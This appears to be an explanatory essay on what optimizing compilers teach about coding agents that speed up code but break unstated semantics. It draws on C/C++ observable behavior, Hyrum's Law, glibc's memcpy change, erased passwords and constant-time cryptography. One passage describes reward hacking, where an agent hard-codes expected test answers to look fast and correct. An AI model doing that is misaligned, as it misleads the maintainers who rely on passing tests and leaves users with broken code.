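# What optimizing compilers teach about coding agents that improve code and break unstated semantics

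## How a faster program can stop doing what its users rely on

Optimizing a program means making it use less time, memory or energy while it still does the same job. For most of the history of computing, programmers have done this by hand, and optimizing compilers have done it automatically whenever somebody builds the program. Recently, coding agents have started doing it too. These are systems built around a large language model that read, edit and run software with little supervision. Compilers and agents have much the same task, which is to make the program faster without changing what it does. Preserving what the program does is harder than making it faster, because somebody first has to say what the program does.

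### What an optimizing compiler does

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, into machine code, the numeric instructions a processor executes. It usually starts by translating the source into an intermediate representation (IR), an internal language that is simpler and more uniform than the source and leaves out most details of the particular processor. The compiler then runs a sequence of passes on the IR. Each pass searches the program for one kind of fact or opportunity and rewrites the code where it can, and the next pass works on the result. After the last pass, the compiler translates the IR into machine code.

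A small C function is enough to show the passes at work:

```c
int seconds(int days) {
    int per_day = 24 * 60 * 60;
    int weeks = days / 7;
    return days * per_day;
}
```

One pass computes constant arithmetic in advance, replacing `24 * 60 * 60` with 86400. Another substitutes that value where it is used, so the last line becomes `return days * 86400`. A third deletes `per_day` and `weeks` because nothing uses them any more. A programmer who stops the finished program in a debugger will not find `weeks`, and compiler writers do not regard that as an error.

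Choosing which passes to run, and in what order, is difficult. Compilers have traditionally relied on rules of thumb that experts tuned by hand, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note in *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilation. A language model can instead choose passes from a fixed list. The compiler still rewrites the code, so a poor choice can make the program slower but should not make it incorrect. The same survey describes systems in which the model writes the new code itself, as coding agents do. These systems can find optimizations that are not on any existing list, but models are unreliable enough that every result needs to be checked.

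### What a coding agent does

Suppose somebody asks an agent to speed up a repository, the collection of files that make up a software project. The agent searches the code for something slow, edits one or more files, and runs the project's tests. Each test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The agent may also time the code before and after the edit. If a test fails or the speedup is too small, it revises the edit and tries again. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, the work usually ends in a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject.

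*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such change. In the scheduling software Cal.com, the function that builds the list of appointment slots took around 6 seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. For each new slot, it looped through every slot it had already built. The agent Devin replaced the loop with a search through a sorted list of slot boundaries, and added a test that fails if the function takes longer than two seconds on up to 2,000 date ranges. The pull request reported a new time of about 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested tightening the limit to one second, and another approved the change. The first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin had opened the pull request, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

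Developers now widely use coding agents for optimization. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) searched 2,807 public repositories and found 1,356 pull requests, submitted between December 2024 and June 2026, in which an agent set out to improve performance. These were under 2% of the agents' pull requests in those repositories, but the share among human pull requests there was nearly identical. The count excludes private code and changes that people submitted after working with an AI assistant, so the real number must be larger.

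The most common remedy in the 1,262 agent fixes that Qi and colleagues collected is caching, which means storing a result and reusing it instead of recomputing it. One agent added a cache to the code that reads a user's Git settings and kept each answer for 30 seconds. If the user changed a setting outside the application, the application could keep using the old value for up to that long. Whether this matters depends on the users and can't be determined from the code alone. The maintainer closed this pull request after 90 minutes. A merge is little assurance that a fix preserves behavior, since 14 of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers re-executed changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered.

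### One function, three versions

It takes only a few lines of Python to see how a rewrite can pass its tests and still do this. The following function removes duplicates from a list by appending each item that it has not yet seen:

```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

Given `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, it appends 3 and 1, skips the second 3, appends 2 and returns `[3, 1, 2]`. It is slow on long lists because each `not in` compares the new item with the results collected so far. A list of *n* different items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 items.

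An agent replaces the body with a single line, `return list(set(items))`. A Python set holds each item once. It locates an item by its hash, a number computed from the item's value, so checking whether the item is already there takes only a few steps on average. In the timings of the tutorial *Remove Duplicates From a List*, the loop took 634 milliseconds and the set took 11, making the set more than 50 times faster.

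But the new function returns the items in a different order. Sets do not record the order of insertion, according to Python's library reference. In the standard implementation of Python, the result for `[3, 1, 3, 2]` is `[1, 2, 3]`. The numbers come out in ascending order because the hash of a small whole number is the number itself and the set happens to store these numbers that way, not because it sorts them. With strings, the order can change from one run of the program to the next, because Python by default mixes a random value into their hashes each time it starts.

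A quick trial can easily miss the difference. A tutorial from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends `list(set(numbers))` as the fastest method, though it warns that this loses the order. For the sample input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 4]`, the tutorial shows the output `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, which the slow loop would also return.

The second change is a new error. An item can go into a set only if it is hashable, which Real Python's *hashable* defines as having a hash that stays constant during the item's lifetime. Lists and dictionaries can change after they are created, so Python gives them no hash. The loop only needs to compare items, so it reduces `[[1, 2], [1, 2]]` to `[[1, 2]]`, but the set version raises a `TypeError` on the same input.

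Now suppose that the project has one test for this function:

```python
assert sorted(unique([3, 1, 3, 2])) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The test passes before and after the rewrite because it sorts the result before comparing, which discards the order, and its input contains only numbers, which are all hashable. The test's author may have added `sorted` to keep the test from depending on a detail.

A more careful agent would write `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. This builds a dictionary, a table of keys and values, with the items as keys. A dictionary also keeps each key only once, and it preserves the order in which keys were added. *bpo-33609* (Inada, 2018) added the order guarantee to Python's documentation as of version 3.7, so this code restores the original order by relying on documented behavior. Unhashable items still cause an error, because dictionary keys must be hashable too.

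| Version | `[3, 1, 3, 2]` | `[[1, 2], [1, 2]]` | Sorted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with `append` | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[[1, 2]]` | passes |
| `list(set(items))` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `TypeError` | passes |
| `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` | `[3, 1, 2]` | `TypeError` | passes |

Catching the error and running the old loop on such lists would restore that behavior too, but the slow code would have to stay in the program.

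### What the function should do

Which of these versions is correct depends on what the function should do, and nobody has said that yet. A specification is a statement of what a program must do. If the only specification is the comment "Return the items without duplicates", all three versions satisfy it on a list of numbers, but it doesn't cover order or nested lists. A contract is a more exact, written statement of which inputs a piece of code must accept and which properties its results must have. A contract for `unique` would therefore have to state whether the order of the results matters and whether the function must accept nested lists.

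Most code has no contract. An optimizer can instead treat the existing version, called the reference program, as the specification for its faster replacement. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) does this, requiring the new function to return the same result as the old one on every input. It argues that specifications are hard to write and often contain errors or omit part of what the author wanted, while every function in an existing codebase already has an implementation that one can read and run. The argument is strong, but the paper acknowledges that equality can be stricter than callers need. If callers only ever pass hashable items to `unique`, the version with `dict.fromkeys` gives them the same results as the loop, but strict equality still rules it out because the two versions differ on unhashable items.

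Once the requirement is settled, tests can check it only on the inputs they contain, but two kinds of tool can cover all inputs. One is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays can be made true, and gives an example if it can. To compare two pieces of code, an engineer can use the solver to search for a counterexample, an input on which their results differ. If none exists, the two agree on every input.

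In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an agent writes a proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. Proof assistants can handle claims that a solver's automatic search can't prove, such as that two quite different algorithms return the same result on lists of any length, but the person or agent has to find the proof.

Such tools matter more for agents than for a well-meaning colleague because agents can engage in reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without accomplishing what the score was meant to measure. For instance, an agent rewarded for speed and for passing tests can store the expected answers to the tested inputs and return those. The resulting program is very fast but useless on any other input.

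The agent that rewrote `unique` took the tests and the comment at face value, without cheating of that kind. It broke unstated semantics, which are behavior of a program that someone relies on but that no specification, test or instruction records. The order of the result is part of these semantics if, for example, a web page shows the list to readers who expect the newest entry first. If nobody cares about the order, it is only a by-product of the loop. The function's code is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart one has to look at the callers, which may be people or code in another repository.

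### Who decides

According to *Performance Tip of the Week #93* (Kennelly, 2025), Google introduced GoodFastHash as a faster alternative to the standard C++ hash function and stated in a comment that its algorithm might change from time to time. Code came to depend on the existing algorithm anyway. Some tests expected the items of a hash table in a particular order, and some production systems used the hashes as lasting keys for stored data. These dependencies then delayed further improvements to the function's speed and quality.

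The comment explicitly permitted a change, and it did not help much. For `unique`, nothing was stated either way. Java's documentation likewise does not guarantee any order for its standard hash table, yet thousands of places in a large company's code may depend on that order, according to *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021). Hyrum's Law, which comes from the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it visibly does, whatever its contract promises.

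When a new Java version changed the order in which the testing framework JUnit ran people's tests, JUnit's developers wrote the old order into the specification, guaranteeing the behavior users relied on. The engineers in the 2021 essay instead made the order of hash tables random in every run, so that nobody could come to rely on it, and filed bug reports against the teams whose tests broke.

An optimizer would lose much of the benefit if it followed the simplest rule and preserved everything that anyone might notice. Kennelly counts changes to visible but unspecified behavior among the large sources of performance gains, and the fiftyfold speed-up of `unique` comes from such a change. So someone with the authority to decide has to tell the optimizer which behavior it must keep.

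For compilers, that authority is the definition of the programming language. A Python compiler may speed up the loop in `unique` in any way, but the compiled function must still return `[3, 1, 2]`, because the language defines what `append` does to a list. An agent, by contrast, edits the source code itself. All three versions of `unique` are valid Python, and the language definition determines what each one does but not which one the callers need. That choice belongs to the people who write the instructions and tests and review the change, but the agent makes it if they leave it open.

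## Observable behavior, or what a compiler promises to preserve

The C and C++ standards define what a compiler must preserve by describing an imaginary computer, called the abstract machine, that runs the source program exactly as written, one operation at a time. *General principles*, the clause of the current C++ draft that defines the machine, calls it parameterized and nondeterministic. Parameterized means that each compiler fills in certain details, such as the size of an `int`, and nondeterministic means that the same program may have several permitted executions on the same input.

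A real compiler has to produce a program whose observable behavior matches that of one permitted execution, but it need not imitate the machine's inner workings. Under the as-if rule, named in a footnote to the draft, a compiler is "free to disregard any requirement of this document" as long as the program's observable behavior is the same as if the requirement had been followed. How much freedom the compiler has depends on what counts as observable.

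### The list

The draft counts these effects:

1. Accesses to volatile objects, which are memory locations that the programmer has marked with the keyword `volatile`. They must happen strictly as they would on the abstract machine.
2. Data that the program delivers to its host environment, usually the operating system, to be written into files.
3. The order of prompts and input on interactive devices. If a program asks "Delete everything?" and waits for a reply, the question must reach the screen before the wait begins. Each compiler defines for itself which devices are interactive.

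Observable behavior does not include running time, memory use, the values of ordinary variables during a calculation, or the memory addresses of those variables. But a program can expose any of these. If it prints an intermediate value, that value becomes part of the output, and the compiler has to preserve it.

Network connections aren't named either. Compilers preserve network messages anyway, because a program sends one by calling a function whose code the compiler usually doesn't have. Without special knowledge about a function, a compiler must not add, remove or reorder calls to it, as Regehr explains in *How to Write a C/C++ Compiler That Respects Volatile*.

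The wording of the list is recent. The older text compared files only at program termination so, read literally, it guaranteed nothing about the log of a server that was still running. *Partial program correctness* (Herring, 2025) proposed the present wording, along with a limit on which guarantees an undefined operation can void. Under the old text, a program that was going to perform an undefined operation lost every guarantee, even for output it had already produced. The draft now protects everything up to the last "observable checkpoint" before the undefined operation. The return from a call that delivers data to a file is such a checkpoint, so a warning delivered that way before the undefined operation must appear.

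Herring also remarks that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define a language that allows optimization and still behaves correctly for a user with a debugger. If the standard treated the variable values seen in a debugger as observable behavior, a compiler could hardly delete or reorder anything.

### A rewrite that replaces everything

This function adds up the whole numbers below *n*:

```cpp
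unsigned sum_below(unsigned n) {
    unsigned total = 0;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; ++i)
        total += i;
    return total;
}
```

For *n* = 5 it adds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns 10. The sum always equals *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so a compiler may generate code for this instead:

```cpp
unsigned sum_below(unsigned n) {
    return (unsigned long long)n * (n - 1) / 2;
}
```

The compiled function no longer contains the variables `total` and `i`, and a call with *n* = 1,000,000,000 takes one multiplication instead of a billion additions. The as-if rule allows this because the compiled function returns the same number as the original for every *n*.

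Matching the loop's result for every *n* takes some care. Suppose that `unsigned` has 32 bits and `unsigned long long` has 64. For *n* = 70,000, the product is 4,899,930,000, which doesn't fit into 32 bits. The wider type holds it, and halving it gives 2,449,965,000, the same as the loop. If the compiler had multiplied in 32 bits, the product would have wrapped around and the function would have returned 302,481,352. In a program that prints the result, that would be a miscompilation, a compiler error that produces a program whose behavior the source program does not allow.

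The return value is not on the standard's list, so it matters only if it eventually affects something that is. If the caller discards the result, the compiler may delete the whole call. But compilers often translate one file at a time, without access to callers in other files, and then they have to keep the return value correct in case one of those callers prints it.

### A rewrite that loses a byte

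The next function is shorter, and the tempting rewrite is much smaller:

```cpp
unsigned read_pair(volatile unsigned char *port) {
    unsigned high = *port;
    unsigned low = *port;
    return high * 256 + low;
}
```

The code reads the same address twice. Without `volatile`, a compiler could read the address once and return `high * 257`, since ordinary memory does not change between two reads unless the program changes it.

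Now suppose the address belongs to the input port of a communications device, and each read takes the next byte from a queue. If the waiting bytes are 18 and 52, the function returns 18 × 256 + 52, or 4,660. The merged version returns 4,626 and leaves 52 in the queue, so every later pair is misaligned by one byte. A test that replaces the device with an ordinary variable would not reveal the error, because both reads of a variable give the same value.

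Programmers use `volatile` to prevent this. The Shape of Code blog post *volatile handling sometimes overly volatile* lists real-time clocks and input ports as locations that change outside the program's control, and notes that writing to some locations has an external effect, such as sending bits down a line. Regehr's *Nine ways to break your systems code using volatile* says that for such locations, the real machine must perform each read and write of the abstract machine. The two machines used to match mainly by accident, because compilers weren't good enough at optimizing to make them differ.

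Compilers have often failed to keep this promise. *Volatiles Are Miscompiled, and What to Do about It* (Eide and Regehr, 2008) reports that all thirteen production-quality C compilers tested generated incorrect code for some volatile accesses. Part of the difficulty is that developers have to remember to make an exception for `volatile` in each optimization, and a single omission can break the promise. Eide and Regehr therefore tried a source-to-source transformer that turned each volatile access into a function call. If `x` was volatile, `y = x` became `y = __volatile_read_int(&x)`. Compilers already had to leave calls to unknown functions alone, so the optimizations needed no exceptions. These results don't give a failure rate for today's compilers, but they show that an exact and well-known promise can still need checking.

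### Four classes of behavior

The as-if rule requires the compiled program to match *one* permitted execution, so the compiler's freedom also depends on how many the standard permits. This differs from one operation to another:

| Class of behavior | What the compiler must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defined | Produce the result that the standard prescribes | Adding 1 to the largest `unsigned` value gives 0 |
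| Implementation-defined | Choose a behavior and document it | The size of an `int` |
| Unspecified | Choose a permitted behavior, without having to document it | The order in which a call evaluates its arguments |
| Undefined | Nothing | Modifying a `const` object |

Unspecified behavior is where a correct compiler can most easily surprise a careful programmer. In the call `add(a(), b())`, suppose that `a` prints the letter a and `b` prints the letter b. The program may print "ab" or "ba", and both observable results are correct. The C++20 draft's *Terms and definitions* does not require the compiler to document which one occurs, so a new version of the compiler may switch the order. A programmer who has only seen "ab" may easily assume that order is guaranteed.

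The same *Terms and definitions* impose "no requirements" on undefined behavior, so compilers optimize as if operations with undefined behavior never happened. Until recently, C++ programmers had no official catalog of these operations. *Undefined Behavior and IFNDR Annexes* (Berne, Doumler and colleagues, 2026) supplied one with 81 entries for the core language, and the C++ committee adopted it in June 2026 for the draft of C++29. One entry covers access to a volatile object through a non-volatile expression. If a programmer drops `volatile` from `read_pair` but still passes it the address of a volatile object, the compiler may merge the reads after all.

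### What users observe

Engineers also use "observable behavior" in a much wider sense than the standard, which limits it to three items. Hyrum's Law, as Wright states it, is that with enough users "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", and he counts anything a user can notice as observable, including speed. A change can therefore preserve all observable behavior in the standard's sense and still break programs, as happened on Linux in 2010.

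The C library function `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another. Its callers must make sure that the two areas do not overlap, and C has a separate function, `memmove`, for areas that do. The rule against overlap is a license, meaning an explicit permission for an optimizer to assume or change something. It lets the implementer of `memcpy` copy the bytes in any order.

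Suppose a program stores the letters `abcdef` and uses `memcpy` to move the last five one place to the left. The source and destination overlap, so the call is an error. If `memcpy` copies one byte at a time from front to back, the result is `bcdeff`, which is what the programmer wanted. If it starts from the back, it copies `f` over `e`, then copies that new `f` over `d`, and so on, until the memory holds `ffffff`. Real implementations copy larger blocks, but the order still matters.

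The developers of glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, replaced `memcpy` with a version meant to run faster on newer processors. The new version copied some data starting from the end, and users began to hear corrupted sound, notably from Adobe's Flash plugin. LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* (2010) traced such problems to programs that ignored `memcpy`'s rule that the source and destination must not overlap. It also reported that the bug report for Fedora, a Linux distribution, had been closed as "not a bug".

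Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, disagreed. In a comment reproduced on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, he described the kernel's "no regressions" rule, under which developers try to preserve any side effects of the kernel's interfaces that people depend on, even unintended ones, unless there is a major reason not to. He saw no real reason to copy backwards, and got the sound back by loading a different `memcpy` ahead of the library's own.

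Fedora's developers had the same argument on their mailing list. Adams, in *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, granted that the standard allows `memcpy` to "explode the universe" when the areas overlap. But Adams still saw the change as an undocumented break from the existing ABI, the set of conventions that let compiled programs and libraries work together, and doubted that a limited gain on certain processors was worth it. Another participant replied that programs whose speed depends on `memcpy` aren't that uncommon and need all the performance they can get. This person suggested that if Fedora wanted to alter glibc, it could make `memcpy` crash on overlapping areas, and the faulty programs would soon be fixed. The old version probably failed on some overlaps too, so its users had been relying on behavior that was usually, but not always, correct.

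The glibc developers were right according to the wording of the standard. But the people who heard the noise had not written the faulty call, and most of them could not correct it because Adobe distributed the plugin only in compiled form. The workaround on Launchpad was to patch the plugin to call `memmove`, and the Launchpad entry eventually listed a released fix for glibc too.

### The C that programmers believe in

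Flash's developers broke a rule that anybody could look up. Many other assumptions about C are harder to judge, because the standard is unclear or because nearly everyone ignores it. *Into the Depths of C* (Memarian, Matthiesen and colleagues, 2016) investigates what the language is in practice. It uses the term "de facto standards" for the behavior that mainstream compilers provide and the assumptions that programmers, existing code and analysis tools make about it. The term is plural because these differ from one another as well as from the ISO standard.

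The researchers wrote 85 questions about pointers and memory, with 196 small test programs. A pointer is a value that refers to a place in memory, usually by its address. The researchers judged the ISO standard unclear on 39 of the questions and the de facto standards unclear on 27. The ISO and de facto standards differed significantly on 27 questions. Some questions fall into more than one of these groups.

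A 2015 survey of 15 simplified questions, sent to programmers through technical mailing lists, a compiler conference and a blog that C experts read, received 323 responses. Of the respondents, 230 reported expertise in C systems programming and 64 in compiler internals. The questions were about whether a technique works in normal compilers and whether real code relies on it, not what the ISO standard permits.

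One question was whether a program can use `<` to compare pointers to two separately allocated objects. Programs do this, for example, to acquire locks in a fixed order so that two threads don't wait for each other forever. The ISO standard clearly prohibits the comparison, yet 60% of respondents said it works, 16% said it works only sometimes and 9% said it does not. A third knew of real code that relies on it, and another 12% knew of such code but thought it shouldn't.

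An even larger share, 73%, expected that a program may compute a pointer outside an array if it brings the pointer back inside before using it. Earlier work had found this habit in 7 of 13 C codebases. The standard permits very little of it, and some compiler developers commented that compilers may optimize on the assumption that it doesn't happen. 76% believed that an array of unsigned characters can hold values of other types. A GCC contributor answered that this is not safe if the compiler can determine the array's declared type.

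Respondents disagreed most clearly about reading a variable that the program has never set. While 43% considered this undefined behavior, 35% expected an arbitrary value that stays the same across reads. Most of the rest chose an answer in between. An optimization that is safe under the first view can break a program that relies on the second.

These figures measure what volunteers believed. One respondent, writing in The Shape of Code's *A survey of opinions on the behavior of various C constructs* (2016), had to guess at times what the questioner meant, and suspected that some of the compiler writers who replied did not write C compilers. Only 1% ticked "I don't know what the question is asking" for the pointer comparison, but people can misread a question without noticing. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the conflicts, which also appeared when the researchers ran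 their test programs. The Clang compiler's error detectors gave no warning on any of the 13 tests about padding, the unused bytes between the fields of a data structure. A stricter tool, tis-interpreter, flagged most of the tests that involved unspecified values.

Developers of large projects sometimes deal with such conflicts by choosing their own dialect. Systems programmers often compile with `-fno-strict-aliasing`, which turns off optimizations based on pointer types. The ISO standard doesn't describe this option, but the C++ draft expressly allows a compiler to guarantee more than the minimum. Turning off these optimizations can slow the program. Memarian and colleagues call switching off another of GCC's analyses "a blunt instrument", since it affects the whole program when only a few places need it.

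A standards committee can also change the rule. *Erroneous behaviour for uninitialized reads* (Köppe, 2023) proposed a new class of behavior in C++ for operations that are wrong but still have a defined effect. Under the current draft, a compiler may report such an operation or stop the program, but it no longer has unlimited freedom. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the committee completed C++26, which includes the new class, for a second time in November 2026 and is sending it to another approval ballot.

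### Naming the observer

Whether the new `memcpy` preserved behavior depends on who was observing. A program that follows the C standard uses `memcpy` only between memory areas that don't overlap, so it can distinguish the two versions only by speed. A person listening to Flash could tell them apart at once. The glibc developers and Torvalds agreed on what the code did but disagreed about which observer mattered.

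A promise to preserve behavior therefore has to specify an observer and list what that observer can observe. In the C++ standard, the observer is the host environment, together with any device behind a volatile address, and the list has three items. The kernel's rule covers a broader group of observers, the people and programs that use the kernel's interfaces, and sets no fixed list of what they can observe, so it needs its exception for major reasons. The strict equality that Ye and colleagues require assumes a caller that examines return values and ignores how long the call takes.

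The instruction "make this faster without changing its behavior" leaves open what observes the behavior and which parts of it must be preserved. The caller of `unique`, for example, could be a web page that shows the items in order or code that only counts them.

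## Properties the standard does not protect, from secrets and timing to rounding

An attacker can observe things that an ordinary caller ignores, such as the bytes a program leaves in memory or the time it takes to process a secret key. The C and C++ standards don't protect either as observable behavior, so a correct compiler may remove a defense that the programmer wrote. In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) don't call such a compiler faulty, because nobody designed it to preserve these defenses.

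### Erasing a password

A program that handles a password should overwrite it after use, so that a later bug can't expose it. This function, adapted from one in their paper, tries to do that:

```c
char *hash_password(void) {
    char pwd[64];
    fgets(pwd, sizeof pwd, stdin);
    char *hash = compute_hash(pwd);
    memset(pwd, 0, sizeof pwd);
    return hash;
}
```

The call to `fgets` reads the password into an array of 64 bytes, and `memset` later fills the array with zeros. A compiler can justify deleting the `memset` call in four steps:

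1. `pwd` is a local variable, so its lifetime ends when the function returns.
2. Nothing reads `pwd` between the `memset` call and the return.
3. No correct program can read `pwd` after the return, because using a variable after its lifetime is undefined behavior.
4. The zeros therefore can't affect the program's output. Writing them is a dead store, a write whose value nothing reads, and the program runs faster without it.

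A loop that sets each byte to zero is a dead store for the same reasons. The C compiler GCC removes dead stores by default when optimization is on, and researchers have formally proved this optimization correct.

On a real machine, the password stays in memory until the program happens to overwrite it. D'Silva and colleagues explain that the correctness proofs assume a simpler machine, on which local variables lose their values when a function returns. They propose defining correctness relative to a stated observer, because someone who can read all of memory can tell whether the password was erased, even though the function returns the same hash either way.

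Other correct optimizations can leak secrets. Suppose a program loads a secret value only if it is running with the right privileges. If the compiler treats that as the usual case, it may load the value first and replace it with zero when the privileges are missing. The final value is correct, but the secret was briefly in memory, which the programmer meant to prevent.

Checking the compiler's output for such leaks is much harder than checking its correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that an algorithm can verify the correctness of a dead-store removal in polynomial time, but that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the removal introduced a new leak. They give an efficient algorithm that removes only the stores it can show are safe to remove, so it keeps some that could have been removed safely.

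### From tricks to memset_explicit

Programmers first tried to write erasures that compilers would not recognize. *What you get is what you C* (Simon, Chisnall and Anderson, 2018) describes the code in two cryptographic libraries. mbedTLS wrote its zeros through a `volatile` pointer, one byte at a time, which can be slow. OpenSSL filled the memory with the results of a deliberately convoluted calculation. Neither method came with a firm guarantee. The developers of LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, concluded that a compiler may remove even volatile writes to a local variable if it can prove that nothing else can reach the variable or read the result.

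Another trick was to put the erasing function in a separate file, so the compiler could not analyze it while compiling the code that called it. Link-time optimization defeats this because it optimizes across the files being combined into the program.

The alternative was to give the operation a name that compilers must treat specially. Microsoft had `SecureZeroMemory`, and the C11 standard had `memset_s`, which few compilers supported. Ojeda (2021), in *memset_explicit*, proposed a function with the same arguments as `memset` for memory that the program needs to clear, and C23 includes it. In `hash_password`, the programmer only has to change the function name in the call.

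C23's guarantee for `memset_explicit` is less definite than the function's name suggests. The draft wording filed with WG21, the C++ committee, gives the function's purpose as making sensitive information inaccessible, and only a footnote says that the write is intended always to happen. Felker (2023) quotes an exchange about a developer's proposed implementation for musl, a C library. In it, Joakim Sindholt objected that part of the implementation served no purpose and went beyond the standard, which states only this intention. In the LLVM discussion *Implement `memset_explicit`*, a participant asked whether an implementation could comply by waiting ten seconds and switching off the machine.

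The committee probably could not have been much stricter without changing the abstract machine, since a correct program cannot check afterwards whether the erasure happened. Library authors can promise more: Sourceware's *Erasing Sensitive Data*, part of the glibc manual, guarantees that the compiler will not remove a call to `memset_explicit` as unnecessary.

Even a guaranteed erasure clears only the memory the programmer names. A processor does its calculations in registers, a small set of fast storage slots. When these run out, the compiled program saves some of their contents on the stack, the memory area that also holds local variables. No variable in the source code refers to these copies. Simon and colleagues tracked secrets through OpenSSL, mbedTLS and GnuPG at run time and found a lot of leftover data on the stack, mostly in short pieces such as 64 bits. They added an annotation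 to Clang that makes a function clear the stack space and registers it has used. To cover the whole program, they also had to recompile the C library and other support code.

### Hiding a key from a clock

The running time of constant-time code reveals nothing about the secrets it processes. Programmers usually try to achieve this by ensuring that no branch or memory address depends on a secret. The expression `bit ? x : y` selects `x` if `bit` is 1 and `y` if it is 0. If `bit` is secret, this can break the rule against secret-dependent branches, because the expression may compile to a branch on `bit`. Processors predict which way a branch will go and take longer when the prediction is wrong, so an attacker with a precise clock may be able to learn `bit`.

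Cryptographers therefore select with arithmetic:

```c
uint32_t pick(bool bit, uint32_t x, uint32_t y) {
    uint32_t mask = 0 - (uint32_t)bit;
    return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
}
```

If `bit` is 1, the subtraction wraps around and `mask` consists of 32 ones. Then `x & mask` is `x`, `y & ~mask` is 0, and the function returns `x`. If `bit` is 0, `mask` is 0 and the function returns `y`. As written, the program performs the same operations in both cases.

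*Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) traces how LLVM can turn such code back into a branch. A pass called InstCombine, which simplifies arithmetic, replaces the masks with `select`, an IR operation that returns one of two values depending on a condition. A later stage translates `select` into processor instructions. On x86-64 this is sometimes a conditional move, which needs no jump, but on RISC-V and MIPS it can be a conditional jump. The result is correct in every case, and nothing in the source code marks the jump as unacceptable.

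Simon and colleagues report that in 2015 Microsoft's compiler inserted such a jump into a constant-time implementation of curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing on keys, and that attackers could then recover key material remotely.

### How often compilers break constant-time code

Simon and colleagues compiled four branch-free selection functions with three versions of Clang for an old 32-bit x86 processor. They compiled each one as a library function and also inlined, meaning copied into the code that calls it. At the common optimization level `-O2`, Clang 3.0 produced a jump in three of the eight cases, and the newer Clang 3.3 and 3.9 did so in six. Declaring the condition as an integer instead of a `bool` reduced the six to three.

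Two of the four functions used the same arithmetic, but one split it across several small functions. Compilation never introduced a jump into that version, but it did into the other. A programmer could hardly have predicted this from the source code.

The researchers worried that each new compiler would recognize more of these tricks. *Binsec/Rel* (2022) extended their test to 4,148 combinations of program, compiler and settings. Newer versions of Clang were not necessarily worse than older ones, though Clang broke more constant-time code at higher optimization levels. GCC's optimizations tended to remove branches instead of adding them.

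Small test functions can't show how much of this reaches the software people use, so Schneider and colleagues compiled eight widely used cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, with many versions of GCC and LLVM and at seven optimization levels. They ran each compiled algorithm in an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, and recorded its jumps and the memory addresses it accessed. They held all random numbers fixed, so any difference between runs with different keys had to come from the key. They also excluded functions whose source code they could identify as already having timing problems.

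Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) contained at least one memory access that did. These problems were more frequent on RISC-V, MIPS and 32-bit x86 than on the most common architectures. They also appeared in the HACL\* library, even though researchers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks.

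The percentages depend on this mix of compilers and processors, and they don't measure successful attacks, since some of the leaks may be useless to an attacker. The researchers recorded only eight runs of each algorithm, so they may also have missed leaks that occur only with unusual keys. When they took code that had compiled safely and moved the mask calculation into its own function, compilers again introduced secret-dependent operations. In the earlier study, dividing up the code had kept it safe, so neither dividing code up nor keeping it together reliably prevents leaks.

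Recent compilers still do this. *obliv-clang* (2026) describes a table lookup that uses masks to hide which entry the program selects. Clang 21.1.0 compiled it into a branch on the secret index. The paper's system turns off the optimization passes that its developers judged unsafe, then checks the compiled code. If the check fails, the system recompiles the affected functions without optimization, which protects the secret but may make the code slower.

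### Ways to ask for constant time

Simon and colleagues wanted programmers to be able to tell the compiler what they need, so they added a function to Clang, `__builtin_ct_choose`, that uses a condition to choose between two values. On 64-bit x86 processors, the compiler turns it into a conditional move only after the other optimizations have finished, so none of them can replace it with a jump. One cryptographic algorithm ran less than 1% slower with the new function than with OpenSSL's handwritten selection code, and another ran about 4% faster.

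This function never became part of the official compiler. In *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits presented a successor, `__builtin_ct_select`, which was then under review. One reviewer, Friedman, remained skeptical of the approach in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2025).

The proposal guaranteed that the time would not depend on the condition. Another reviewer, Tatham (2025), asked for a more exact guarantee in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*, pointing out that the time should not depend on the two values either. Tatham added that the guarantee can depend on the hardware. On Arm processors, for example, it may require the program to run in a mode called DIT, for data-independent timing.

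Developers were still testing the patch in May 2026. Neither LLVM's release notes for version 23.1.0 nor its draft notes for version 24 list the operation among the IR changes.

A compiler can also preserve constant time throughout a program. *FreeSBee* (2026) builds on CompCert, a C compiler with a formal correctness proof, and removes branches on secrets partway through compilation. It cites earlier work for the claim that CompCert's remaining passes preserve the constant-time property.

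Proving such a claim requires comparing two runs of a program with the same public inputs but different secrets. If both runs of the source program take the same branches and use the same memory addresses, then the two runs of the compiled program must also match each other in both respects. An ordinary correctness proof considers one run at a time and checks only that compilation preserves its observable behavior, which does not include branches or addresses.

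### Rounding and the licenses to change it

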